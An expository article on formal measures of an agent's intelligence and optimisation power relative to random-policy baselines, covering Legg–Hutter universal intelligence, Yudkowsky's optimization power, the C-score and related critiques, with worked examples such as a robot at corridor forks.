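# Measuring an agent's intelligence against random policies

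## Policies, expected utility and random baselines

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a chess program, an animal or a person. Several formal definitions of intelligence compare an agent's choices with random ones. A researcher fixes a goal, then works out how well the agent's choices serve it and how well random choices would have. Depending on the definition, the score is higher the less often random choices would do as well as the agent, or the more the agent outperforms random choices.

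We can ask what such scores measure and whether we can infer from them what an agent wants. If a robot scores very highly at the goal of stacking red blocks, that may or may not be good evidence that it is trying to stack them. To answer these questions, we need a few definitions, most of them from the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn by acting and seeing what happens.

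### A robot at a fork

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history of observations and actions. For example, suppose a robot is at a fork in a corridor. A lamp lights up on the left or the right, each half the time, and then the robot turns left or right. "Turn towards the lamp", "always turn left" and "ignore the lamp and flip a coin" are all policies. A policy also covers cases that never come up, so a robot that has only ever seen the left lamp still has some response to the right one. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, don't restrict how an agent arrives at its choices, so two machines that work differently inside but respond in the same way have the same policy.

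A utility function, U, assigns a number to each possible history, and higher is better for the agent. If there is food down one of the two corridors, U could be 1 for every history in which the robot reaches the food and 0 for every other history. Much of the literature uses a narrower kind of utility, the sum of the rewards received at each step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, assign utilities to whole histories instead, to cover agents that care about something other than an external reward signal.

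U must specify how to weigh early success against late success. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which the reward each round is the agent's last action, 0 or 1. One agent flips a coin every round. Another plays 0 for a hundred rounds, then 1 until round 5,000, and flips a coin from then on. The first agent is ahead after 100 rounds, with about 50 to the second's 0, but behind after 5,000, with about 2,500 to about 4,900. Their long-run average rewards are equal. Which agent is better therefore depends on the choice of U.

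An environment is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation, given the actions and observations so far. The environment prior, ζ, is the probability distribution over environments that we use to compute a policy's expected utility. For the robot, let ζ give probability 3/4 to an environment where the food is always on the lit side, and 1/4 to an environment where the food is always on the left, whichever side is lit.

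Expected utility is then the average of U, with each history weighted by its probability. A robot that turns towards the lamp finds the food every time in the first environment and half the time in the second, so its expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875. Always turning left gives 0.625, always turning right 0.375, and turning away from the lamp 0.125. Flipping a coin gives 0.5. In general, for a policy π,

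EU(π) = Σ ζ(ν) × P(h | π, ν) × U(h),

where the sum runs over every environment ν and every complete history h. The middle factor is itself a product, as Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, set it out: at each step, multiply the probability that the policy gives to the action by the probability that the environment gives to the observation.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example with many rounds. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 each round. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the game before the reward arrives. The reward in round t is weighted by 2^−t. Always choosing action 1 has an expected utility of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing action 2 has a lower expected utility, 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, despite its larger reward.

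### Why 0.875 means nothing by itself

The lamp-following robot has an expected utility of 0.875. Is that a lot?

The numerical value of an expected utility depends on an arbitrary zero and unit, as a temperature reading does in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with the umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet 0, and staying dry without it 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If we multiply every utility by 100 and add 7, the expected utilities become 507 and 407, and she still takes it. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which option expected utility theory recommends. Conversely, Denti (2015)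 proves in *Expected Utility*, a teaching note from MIT, that if two utility functions of the expected-utility kind represent the same preferences, each is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

(The gaps between outcomes are not arbitrary. Give the walker utilities of 4, 2 and 8 in place of 5, 0 and 10. The order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now wins by 4.4 to 4.)

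If we assign the robot a utility of 1,000 for food and 999 for no food, its preferences stay the same, but the worst policy in the corridor now has an expected utility of 999.125. Raw utility can't measure intelligence, because we can shift it to any value without changing the agent, the goal or the world.

One solution is to choose a fixed scale, as Legg and Hutter do. They define an agent's intelligence as its expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones, and they require that rewards are never negative and never total more than 1. This gives each agent a definite score, but part of that score doesn't depend on the agent. An environment that gives a reward of 0.9 whatever the agent does adds the same amount to every agent's score.

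The other way is to compare the agent with a baseline policy. In most interesting environments, nobody knows the best possible policy. Not every environment has a "do nothing" action, and where there is one, it might be an excellent move. Random policies need only a list of the available actions. They are also a natural low point. Legg and Hutter put the uniformly random agent at the bottom of their scale because it doesn't exploit even the simplest regularities in its environment. They leave aside agents that actively try to do badly, which can score lower. The robot that turns away from the lamp gets 0.125, well below the coin-flipper's 0.5, and it needs to see the lamp in order to do that badly.

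Given a baseline for comparison, two kinds of measure stay the same when the zero and unit of the utility scale change. One is a ratio of differences in expected utility. The other is a rank. Kosoy's intelligence score is rank-based, since it depends on the share of random policies that do at least as well as the agent.

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, also use a random baseline to measure the intelligence of living things. Their measure is the base-10 logarithm of the dissipative work a random walk would need divided by the dissipative work the organism actually does. An organism that does a thousandth of the random walk's work scores 3. They can use a plain ratio because dissipative work, unlike utility, has a true zero.

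### "Random" is a choice

The baseline, ξ, is the probability distribution that supplies the random policies for the comparison. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define it as a distribution over deterministic policies, which never choose actions at random, and their definition works with any such distribution. (Kim and Lee instead use ξ for a weighted mixture of environments.) Several reasonable choices of ξ exist, and they give different results even for a robot that makes a single turn.

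One possible baseline is a uniform distribution over action sequences. The robot has two sequences, "left" and "right", with expected utilities of 0.625 and 0.375. A sequence fixed in advance can't react to the lamp, so none drawn from this baseline reaches 0.875.

A random agent can also flip a fresh coin at each step, as Legg and Hutter's does. This agent is a single policy with a single expected utility, 0.5. A baseline with only this policy has no spread, so we can use it to tell whether an agent beats chance and by how much, but not how often chance would do as well.

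To get a spread of expected utilities, we have to flip a coin in advance for each situation the robot might meet, write the results in a table, and let the robot follow the table. There are two situations (lamp on the left, lamp on the right), so there are four possible tables, each with probability 1/4. These are the four deterministic policies from before, with expected utilities of 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. Someone watching a single run couldn't tell whether the coins were flipped in advance or on the spot. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but when the coins are flipped in advance, one draw in four equals the lamp-follower.

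The two uniform baselines become very different as the number of steps grows. With ten forks in a row and a lamp at each, there are 1,024 sequences of turns. But a table needs an entry for every sequence of lamps so far, which makes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 entries and 2 to the power 2,046 possible tables. Nearly all of these tables are too random to have a short description.

A uniform random policy is not entirely neutral, because it depends on how we count the actions. If we give the robot a second lever that turns it left, a uniform choice among the three levers sends it left two times in three.

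The last candidate is to draw programs instead of actions, with short programs more likely than long ones. Suppose the two policies that ignore the lamp take 2 bits to write down and the two that use it take 4. If we weight each policy by 2 to the power of minus its length and rescale the weights to sum to one, the first two get 0.4 each and the other two get 0.1 each. The chance of drawing the lamp-follower therefore falls from one in four to one in ten.

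### Description complexity

Those lengths of 2 and 4 bits were invented. The official version uses description complexity, K, also known as Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object on a fixed universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. A simplicity prior is a probability distribution that gives an object of description complexity K a weight of about 2 to the power −K. Ten extra bits of complexity cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. (The theory uses machines on which no valid program is the beginning of another, and this keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1.)

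Priors over environments can be built the same way. There are infinitely many computable environments, so no uniform distribution over them exists, and some must get more weight than others. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, using an example from intelligence tests. Almost everyone who is asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. We prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximises expected utility under a prior of this kind. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), simpler environments and reward functions are exponentially more likely for AIXI before it has observed anything. Kosoy and Appel suggest simplicity priors for both ζ and ξ.

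One problem is that K depends on the choice of universal machine, though only up to a constant. Suppose an interpreter c bits long lets universal machine V run programs written for another universal machine, W. With the interpreter in front of any program for W, V produces the same output, so an object's complexity on V is at most c bits more than its complexity on W. Since c is the same for every object, it hardly matters for very complex ones. But a difference of c bits in K changes the prior by a factor of 2^c, and Legg and Hutter accept that changing the machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents, at least between simple machines, and possibly significant for agents less complex than the machine itself.

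The other problem is that no program can compute K. If one could, we could use it to write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. Writing down the number "one million" takes about 20 bits, and the rest of the program has some fixed length, say a few thousand bits. So a program of a few thousand bits would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. (If the fixed part is longer than that, a bigger number than a million works.) Any program that prints a string gives an upper bound on its complexity, but in general there is no way to be sure that a shorter program doesn't exist. A score defined with K itself can therefore be used to prove theorems but can't be run as a test on a machine. Legg and Hutter suggest substitutes for K that count running time as well as length.

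### Ten turns

A smaller example avoids all of these difficulties. An agent comes to ten forks in a row and turns left or right at each, with no lamps or anything else to observe. ζ puts all its weight on the only environment. A deterministic policy is a string of ten letters, such as RRLRLLRRRL, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. The utility of a history is its number of right turns, from 0 to 10.

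The baseline ξ is uniform, so each string has a probability of 1/1,024. RRRRRRRRRR is as likely as RLLRLRRRLL, although a simplicity prior would normally favour the all-right string. We don't use a simplicity prior because an interpreter takes far more than ten bits, so with strings this short, the choice of machine could produce nearly any ranking of the 1,024 strings by complexity.

One string has no right turns, 10 have one, 45 have two, 120 have three, 210 have four and 252 have five. The counts then fall symmetrically, from 210 strings with six right turns to one string with ten. The strings average 5 right turns, which is also the expected utility of an agent that flips a coin at every fork.

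## Yudkowsky's optimization power and its extension to actions

We can score a run of the ten-turn example by its outcome alone, without mentioning policies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and decision theory, proposed a measure of this kind, which he calls optimization power, in the blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Most of the later work on it is also in blog posts and the comments under them.

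The calculation needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure on the space of outcomes. With finitely many outcomes, the measure can be a simple count. Start from the outcome the agent achieved and collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, including that one. Divide their total measure by the measure of the whole space. This gives the chance that a random pick from the space would be at least as good. Optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of that chance, in bits:

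OP(x) = log₂ (measure of all outcomes / measure of outcomes at least as good as x).

Suppose the agent makes eight right turns. Of the 1,024 strings, 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 have eight or more right turns, so the agent's optimization power is log₂(1,024/56) = 4.2 bits. Ten right turns would score 10 bits, and no right turns would score 0.

*How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012) quotes the stock example of a solution so good that it would take a million random tries to match. Its optimisation power is log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits. Each further bit halves the chance that a random try does as well. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the raw chances are usually far smaller than one in a million. A trillion random shuffles of a book's letters would come nowhere near producing a play as good as Shakespeare's.

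Yudkowsky describes the measure as the probabilities that outcomes would have without optimization. The number of bits is then how much the outcome would surprise you if you believed there was no optimizer. He also relates optimization to entropy. Suppose one switch decides whether the world is saved, and you don't know its setting. Forcing it to "saved" counts as one bit of optimization. The second law of thermodynamics requires you to dump a bit of entropy somewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, but we don't care about the photon. The disorder in the things you care about has therefore gone down, even though physical entropy has not. If we cared equally about every variable in the universe, optimization would be impossible.

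### Inferring preferences and power together

So far we have assumed that we know what the agent wants. For cases where we don't, Yudkowsky suggests spending the evidence in stages. Use some of the observations to infer the mind's preference ordering. Use those preferences to work out its power. Then use both to predict what happens next. The gain in predictive accuracy should exceed the cost of assuming that there is a mind with unknown preferences around. (Whether we can soundly infer both from the same behaviour is a harder question.)

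He compares this with minimum message length, a version of Occam's razor that favours the hypothesis with the shortest total description of hypothesis and data. In the ten-turn example, suppose an agent repeats the ten turns many times and goes right at least nine times in every run. Listing a run turn by turn takes 10 bits. If we first state that the agent prefers right turns and makes at least nine, only 11 strings are possible, and picking one takes log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. This saves 6.5 bits per run, which equals the optimization power of nine right turns. If stating the preference and the power takes 20 bits, the agent hypothesis gives a slightly longer total description after three runs (30.4 bits against 30) and a shorter one after four (33.8 against 40).

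Counting the bits needed to state the preference also deals with far-fetched goals. If thirty coin flips come out in some random-looking sequence, we could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. This mind would have 30 bits of optimization power, but we would need about 30 bits to say which sequence it wanted, so the claim would save no bits. In a follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky asks for a prior over utility functions that gives very little probability to hypotheses such as a lottery wanting six particular numbers to win on a particular day.

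A hypothesis that saves bits must still do better than the alternatives. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it "wants" to land heads predicts no better than saying that it always does. In Yudkowsky's view, talking about goals is useful when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it. Its usefulness therefore depends partly on the observer. A powerful enough mind could model a human brain as a machine, without needing to describe it in terms of goals.

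One reader objected that the score is like a p-value. It uses the probability of all outcomes at least as good as the one that happened, but to compare two hypotheses you need the probability of the actual outcome under each one. If we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though a random outcome would be that good only once in 1,024 times.

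### The choice of measure, luck and impossible outcomes

In the ten-turn example we counted strings. If we count the eleven possible totals instead, eight right turns is among the top three, so the same agent scores 1.9 bits instead of 4.2. A commenter on the follow-up post asked Yudkowsky how he would choose the measure for real problems, where solutions aren't discrete and we can't simply count them.

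One answer is to take his remark about the absence of optimization literally. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) uses a default distribution, the probabilities of outcomes if the agent doesn't act. One example in the comments is a room-tidying robot. A room that would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot ends up tidy with it, so the robot has 11 bits of optimization power. Other commenters found it odd for the robot's power to depend on somebody's beliefs, and asked whether it would vanish for an observer who knew exactly what the robot would do. It wouldn't, because the comparison is with a room that has no robot. We could replace the beliefs with an experiment that compares two identical messy rooms, one with the robot and one without.

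The agent is harder to remove when it isn't a separate box. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you'll arrive, even though you can't predict his turns. The baseline is a friend who turns at random. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, quotes the essay *Meaning & Agency*, which objects that this baseline is artificial. To construct it, we have to forget the friend's purpose but keep everything else we know about the world, which requires having already located the agent.

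Even with the right measure, the score doesn't distinguish luck from skill, because it depends only on the result. An agent that flips a coin at each of ten forks has an 11 in 1,024 chance of making at least nine right turns, which would give it a score of at least 6.5 bits. Its average score is about 1.1 bits, although it isn't trying to do anything. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that games range from fair roulette, which intelligence can't influence, through blackjack to chess and Go. Someone who wins a bet on one number on a 37-slot roulette wheel has 5.2 bits of optimization power.

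The same reader asked how to handle desirable outcomes that are impossible. If we count sixteen outcomes and the best seven are out of reach, a perfect agent gets the eighth best and scores only 1 bit. Impossible bad outcomes inflate the score instead. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* ranked "the laws of physics continue unbroken" first and added a huge number of ways to break them below it, which makes anything count as a superb optimizer. A default distribution deals with both problems by giving impossible outcomes no weight, but it doesn't correct for luck.

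### Easy problems and unlimited resources

Optimization power also leaves out how much work the agent did. In the comments on Armstrong's post, a critic complained that exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best, gets the highest possible score although the algorithm is "brain-dead". The reply was that the measure uses the outcome the agent achieves. If an AI will be smashed in a year unless it produces something, and its search is still unfinished by then, it scores zero. The critic accepted most of this but pointed out that exhaustive search then scores differently with ten minutes than with ten years. So the score applies to an algorithm only in combination with its hardware and time limit.

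Another commenter compared two problems that a random guesser is equally likely to solve. The first is to find y such that x + y = z, given x and z. The second is to find values for the variables in a logical formula that make it true. If each problem has one correct answer among 2²⁰ candidates, solving either one is worth 20 bits. But the first takes only subtraction, while nobody knows an efficient general method for the second. A pocket calculator that solved the first would therefore get the same score as a machine that could solve every such formula.

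Yudkowsky's answer to a similar example is that our sense of difficulty includes our own intelligence. A reader, Toby, had asked about printing ten million bits with no two neighbours different. Only two strings qualify (all zeros and all ones), so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. A nice-sounding MP3 file of the same length counts as fewer bits, because far more strings qualify, yet it seems much harder to make. Yudkowsky replied that we find the first task easy because the short program that solves it occurs to us without effort. If you could only try random strings and be told whether each one qualified, the first task would be harder. He thinks we should build a measure of impressiveness from optimization power plus facts about how humans search. For instance, Deep Blue's programmers did their work once for all of its chess games, while the program has to search again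 in each game.

Yudkowsky distinguishes optimization power from intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson asked him how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. He defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, and at first he suggested measuring it by dividing optimization power by the resources used.

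In the follow-up post, Yudkowsky agrees with Hanson that this division is naive. Suppose one mind gets 40 bits with a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios are the same, but they may not be equally well designed, since a random search would need about 10¹² tries to match the first and about 10²⁴ to match the second. Yudkowsky still wants resources to count, because otherwise natural selection, which had 3.85 billion years to work, would look as intelligent as human engineers. But he concedes that he may have to give up on a single number and settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

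### The C-score

To remove luck, we can score the choice and not the result. Yudkowsky mentions this option himself: if we know the probable consequences of a plan and have a utility function, we can ask how improbably high the plan's expected utility is, compared with all possible plans. levin (2018), in *A universal score for optimizers*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, turns the idea into a formula. If A is the set of available actions and the agent takes action â, then

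C(u, â) = −log( n(a : u(a) ≥ u(â)) / n(A) ),

where n counts actions and u(a) is the utility of taking action a. The fraction is the chance that a bot that picks actions at random does at least as well as the agent.

The definition assumes a deterministic world, but an action can also be a whole policy. In levin's chess example, A is a set of policies and u is the probability of winning. In a comment on the post, Kosoy said that policies are the right objects to use whenever the environment involves chance, and her intelligence score is the version of this definition for policies.

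The roulette player now scores 0 bits instead of 5.2, whether or not the player wins. Each number has the same 1 in 37 chance, so all the bets tie and the fraction is 1. The agent that flips a coin at each fork has an expected utility of 5, which 638 of the 1,024 strings match or exceed, so it now scores 0.7 bits however the coins land. Unreachable outcomes can't distort the score, because only available actions are counted.

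The choice of measure is still a problem. Alex Mennen pointed out in a comment that merging several similar actions into one changes the score, and levin agreed. The C-score also ignores computing power, which levin lists as one of its properties. But levin accepts that some games are much easier to optimize than others, and suggests that the length of the shortest proof that an action leads to its utility might help measure the difference.

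Another problem is that an agent can raise its score by repeating the same action. Suppose an agent names a number from 1 to 10 and gets that number as its utility. It says 8. Three of the ten options are at least as good, so it scores 1.7 bits. If it plays twice and says 8 both times, 15 of the 100 possible pairs have a total of at least 16, so it scores 2.7 bits. With three rounds it scores 3.6 bits, and with four, 4.3. The agent's choices are no better in later rounds, but its score keeps rising because the average of random choices clusters more tightly around 5.5 as rounds are added. Kosoy suggested drawing random programs instead of random actions. A program that always says 9 has some fixed probability of being drawn, and it beats the agent however long the game lasts. If that probability is 2⁻³⁰, the agent's score can never exceed 30 bits.

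### Estimating the score of a chess player

In principle, we can estimate the C-score by sampling random policies, finding the fraction that do at least as well as the agent, and taking the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction. This doesn't work for a strong chess player, because none of the sampled policies will do as well. Suppose that matching the player takes 40 good moves and that a random policy finds each with probability 1/10. Then one policy in 10⁴⁰ matches the player, and the score is about 133 bits. From a million draws without a success, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the fraction is below about three in a million, which gives a lower bound of about 18 bits. We could easily get the same bound for a much weaker player.

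levin's main suggestion is rare-event sampling, which means making good policies more likely and then correcting for the bias. Take the string RRRRRRRRRR, with a true score of 10 bits, and a budget of 1,000 draws. With uniform draws we expect about one success, and there is a 38% chance of getting none. Now draw strings in which each turn is right with probability 0.9. The all-right string comes up about 349 times in 1,000. We count each success as 0.0028 instead of 1, since the string is that much less likely under the uniform baseline (1/1,024 divided by 0.349). The estimate is 349 × 0.0028 / 1,000, or about 1/1,024, which is correct.

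We could do this only because we knew that right turns were good. For chess, we would need a better player than the one we are measuring to supply the bias. levin finds this fitting, arguing that you need to be about as smart as an agent to measure how smart it is. If the biased sampler never produces some kinds of strong play, the estimated fraction will be too low and the score too high.

Some rare-event methods don't need an expert from the start. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (Bréhier and Lelièvre, 2019) studies one of these, adaptive multilevel splitting, for random processes. Applied to policies, it might start with a batch of random policies, discard the worse half, refill the batch with altered copies of the survivors that are no worse than the cut-off, and repeat. Each round halves the fraction of the baseline that remains, so the number of rounds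 needed to reach the agent's level is roughly its score in bits. That would be about 133 rounds instead of 10⁴⁰ draws. It would work only if small changes to a good chess policy often led to another good one, and if the copies fairly represented all the policies above the cut-off. levin also wonders whether we could infer a player's score from how much the player improves when we add a tree search, but has only an intuition that this might work.

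### Six conditions on a measure of optimisation

The C-score still ignores how much better one action is than another. Mennen described one agent that can get utilities of 0, 0.9 or 1 and takes the 0.9, and another that can get 0, 0.1 or 1 and takes the 0.1. Each picks the second best of three actions, so their scores are equal, although the first looks much more successful. But levin thought they were equally good optimizers, because only the order of the utilities matters in a deterministic game. Mennen replied that an agent with full information has no reason to miss the best action. If the agents missed it because they were uncertain, the first needed to make only a small error, while the second had to make a large one.

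MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first tried to fix this by weighting each outcome by its utility above the worst possible outcome. They dropped this version because, they say, adding a terrible outcome with zero probability could make the score arbitrarily low, but that doesn't follow from their formula. Eight right turns score 3.5 bits on the weighted version. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of minus a million gives all the possible outcomes nearly equal weights and raises the score to 4.2 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure. They were still right to reject the weighted version, since an outcome that can't happen shouldn't change the score.

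In *Optimisation Measures* they start from conditions instead. The measure should depend on the default distribution, the distribution of outcomes that the agent brings about, and the utility function, in the following way:

- Small changes in any of the three cause only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
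- If the agent leaves expected utility where it was by default, the score is zero.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- If the agent randomises between two distributions of outcomes, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

They also want the measure to be "interesting and not weird", by which they mainly mean that it shouldn't just be expected utility again.

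Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the outcomes an agent may bring about, fails three of the conditions. It jumps when a slightly worse outcome rises to a tie, because that outcome is then counted among those at least as good. It gives 1.1 bits to the coin-flipper, who changes nothing. It can also give a higher score to a lower expected utility. For example, if three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default, getting the 3 for certain scores 0.58 bits, but a coin flip between 0 and 4 scores 0.79 bits with an expected utility of only 2.

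Alex Altair proposed an earlier measure in 2012, based on how fast expected utility grows relative to its size. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel translate it as the gain in expected utility divided by the absolute value of the default expected utility. For ten right turns, this is 5/5 = 1. But adding 1,000 to every utility lowers it to 5/1,005, so the measure depends on the scale's arbitrary zero.

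Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up only the condition about randomising. An agent's score is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would make it do at least as well as the agent. Size is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the agent makes things worse, its score is minus the size of the smallest change that would undo the damage. If success has a default probability of 1/2, an agent that raises it to 3/4 scores 0.2 bits, and one that raises it to 0.99 scores 2.3 bits. An agent that makes success certain scores infinity, because of the direction in which the definition takes the divergence.

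MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prove that a measure satisfies all six conditions if and only if it is the agent's expected utility on a scale whose zero is the default expected utility. The unit can be anything that varies continuously with the default distribution and the preferences. In outline, the condition about randomising makes the score an average of one number per outcome. Since higher expected utility must mean a higher score, these numbers must rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do, so they are the same utilities apart from the choice of zero and unit. The condition about unchanged expected utility then fixes the zero.

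The theorem doesn't show that the whole list can't be satisfied, although they present it that way. The six formal conditions are compatible, and "interesting" has no formal definition. They call the result "moderately strong evidence" that any such measure is uninteresting, and they leave open that a subtle choice of unit might produce something new. The conditions are also open to doubt. One commenter asked why getting away with robbing someone at gunpoint should take less optimization power than getting a menial job, just because the job pays more.

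If we keep all six conditions in the ten-turn example and use the gap between the best and worst outcomes as the unit, the score is the expected number of right turns minus 5, all divided by 10. An agent that always turns right gets 0.5, one that flips coins gets 0, and one that always turns left gets −0.5.

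## Reward scores that set random play at zero

The last of these scores subtracts the random average from the agent's expected utility in one known environment. Legg and Hutter's measure covers all computable environments at once, and in its original form it subtracts nothing. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ),

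where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that the policy gets in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's description complexity. So Υ is an expected utility, with total reward as U and a simplicity prior as ζ. An environment here includes the rule for giving rewards. A maze with food at the exit and the same maze with food at the entrance are two environments.

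Suppose there were only two environments. One has a complexity of 3 bits and gives a reward of 1 for turning left at a fork. The other has a complexity of 5 bits and gives a reward of 1 for turning right. "Always turn left" scores 1/8 and "always turn right" scores 1/32, a quarter as much, because the environment that rewards turning right takes two more bits to describe.

The sum leaves out environments that no program can describe, since nobody could use them in a test on a computer and most would have little structure for an agent to learn. Environments can still involve chance, because a program can state that each side of a coin has a probability of 1/2 even though it can't predict a run of flips.

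The cap on total reward keeps the sum finite, which other measures do by discounting later rewards. If each reward counts for 5% less than the one before, an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. That is enough for tic-tac-toe, but any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks. With a cap instead, each environment can spread its rewards over as many steps as its task needs.

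The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. A very complex environment could give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because they want the score to favour agents that use Occam's razor. In their example, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for each yes and loses it for each no. By round 13 a sensible player says yes every time, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no and live. Over all environments, though, the sensible player does better, because an environment with a special rule for round 13 takes extra bits to describe and so gets less weight.

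*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) raise a more practical objection. They estimate that environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the weight, so a genius who is bad at very simple things would get a low score.

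### No natural zero

If the weights sum to 1, every score is above 0 and below 1, since some environments give full reward whatever the agent does and others give none. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) identify AIXI as the agent with the highest score, provided it uses these weights as its prior. The lowest score belongs to a version of AIXI that minimises expected reward, which is just as hard to build.

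Random play scores somewhere between the minimum and the maximum, and the definition doesn't fix where. In one of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's examples, a robot has three buttons, and each round a ball appears at random above one of them. Pressing the button under the ball gives a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on, for a maximum total of 1. A robot that always presses the first button has an expected total reward of 1/3, and so does one that presses buttons at random. A third of the maximum is therefore no better than random play here, and the score for random play differs between environments.

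If we choose a symmetric prior, random play scores exactly 1/2. Leike and Hutter consider this choice natural and credit it to Legg and Veness (2011) in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but it is an extra assumption.

### The universal machine can reverse the ranking

If a different universal machine gave the left-turn environment 5 bits and the right-turn environment 3, "always turn right" would score higher. Leike and Hutter prove that such effects can be as large as possible, even for AIXI, although Legg and Hutter had expected them to be minor for highly capable agents.

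The proof uses an environment that never gives any reward if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and gives full reward forever if it starts with any other. This environment is computable even though AIXI isn't, because its program only has to specify one action. A new prior gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and shares out the other 0.1% as before. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the prior is still universal. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

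The same trick can give a useless policy, such as doing nothing, almost the highest possible score. The prior only has to put nearly all its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing and withholds all reward once it does anything else. AIXI with such a prior sticks to the favoured policy unless it expects almost no reward from it. It could then spend its life predicting only every third bit of a sequence correctly, even though coin flips would get half of them right.

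There is even a machine on which all policies get the same score, provided that rewards count only for a fixed number of steps, m. If there are two actions, the machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key. At each step where the key has a 1, it swaps the agent's action for the other one before the environment receives it. All keys are equally likely, so the environment receives random actions whatever the agent does.

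These machines look contrived, but nobody has a good definition of a natural one. Requiring that each machine can run the other's programs with a short interpreter wouldn't exclude the prior that favours doing nothing. To make AIXI stick to doing nothing whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, the contrived machine needs an interpreter of at most 10 bits for the ordinary machine's programs. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the favoured policy, but it is also short because "do nothing" is easy to describe. Leike and Hutter add that any such requirement just moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine.

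Alexander and Hutter (2021) suggest in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* that this dependence on the machine could be useful. To measure chess intelligence, for example, we could choose a machine on which chess environments are the easiest to program. That seems reasonable, but it means we can't interpret a Legg–Hutter score without knowing the machine.

### Balanced environments

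Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that people could run in practice. They noticed that when rewards are never negative, a random agent's total goes up with every extra round, so a rising total could mean that the agent is learning or just that the test is long. Averaging the reward per round doesn't work under Legg and Hutter's cap either, because the cap limits total reward to 1, and every agent's average therefore approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

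They drop the cap and let each reward range from −1 to 1. They call an environment balanced if a random agent's expected reward is 0. This excludes benevolent environments, where that expected reward is positive, and hostile ones, where it is negative. In a balanced environment, a positive average means the agent does better than chance, however many rounds there are.

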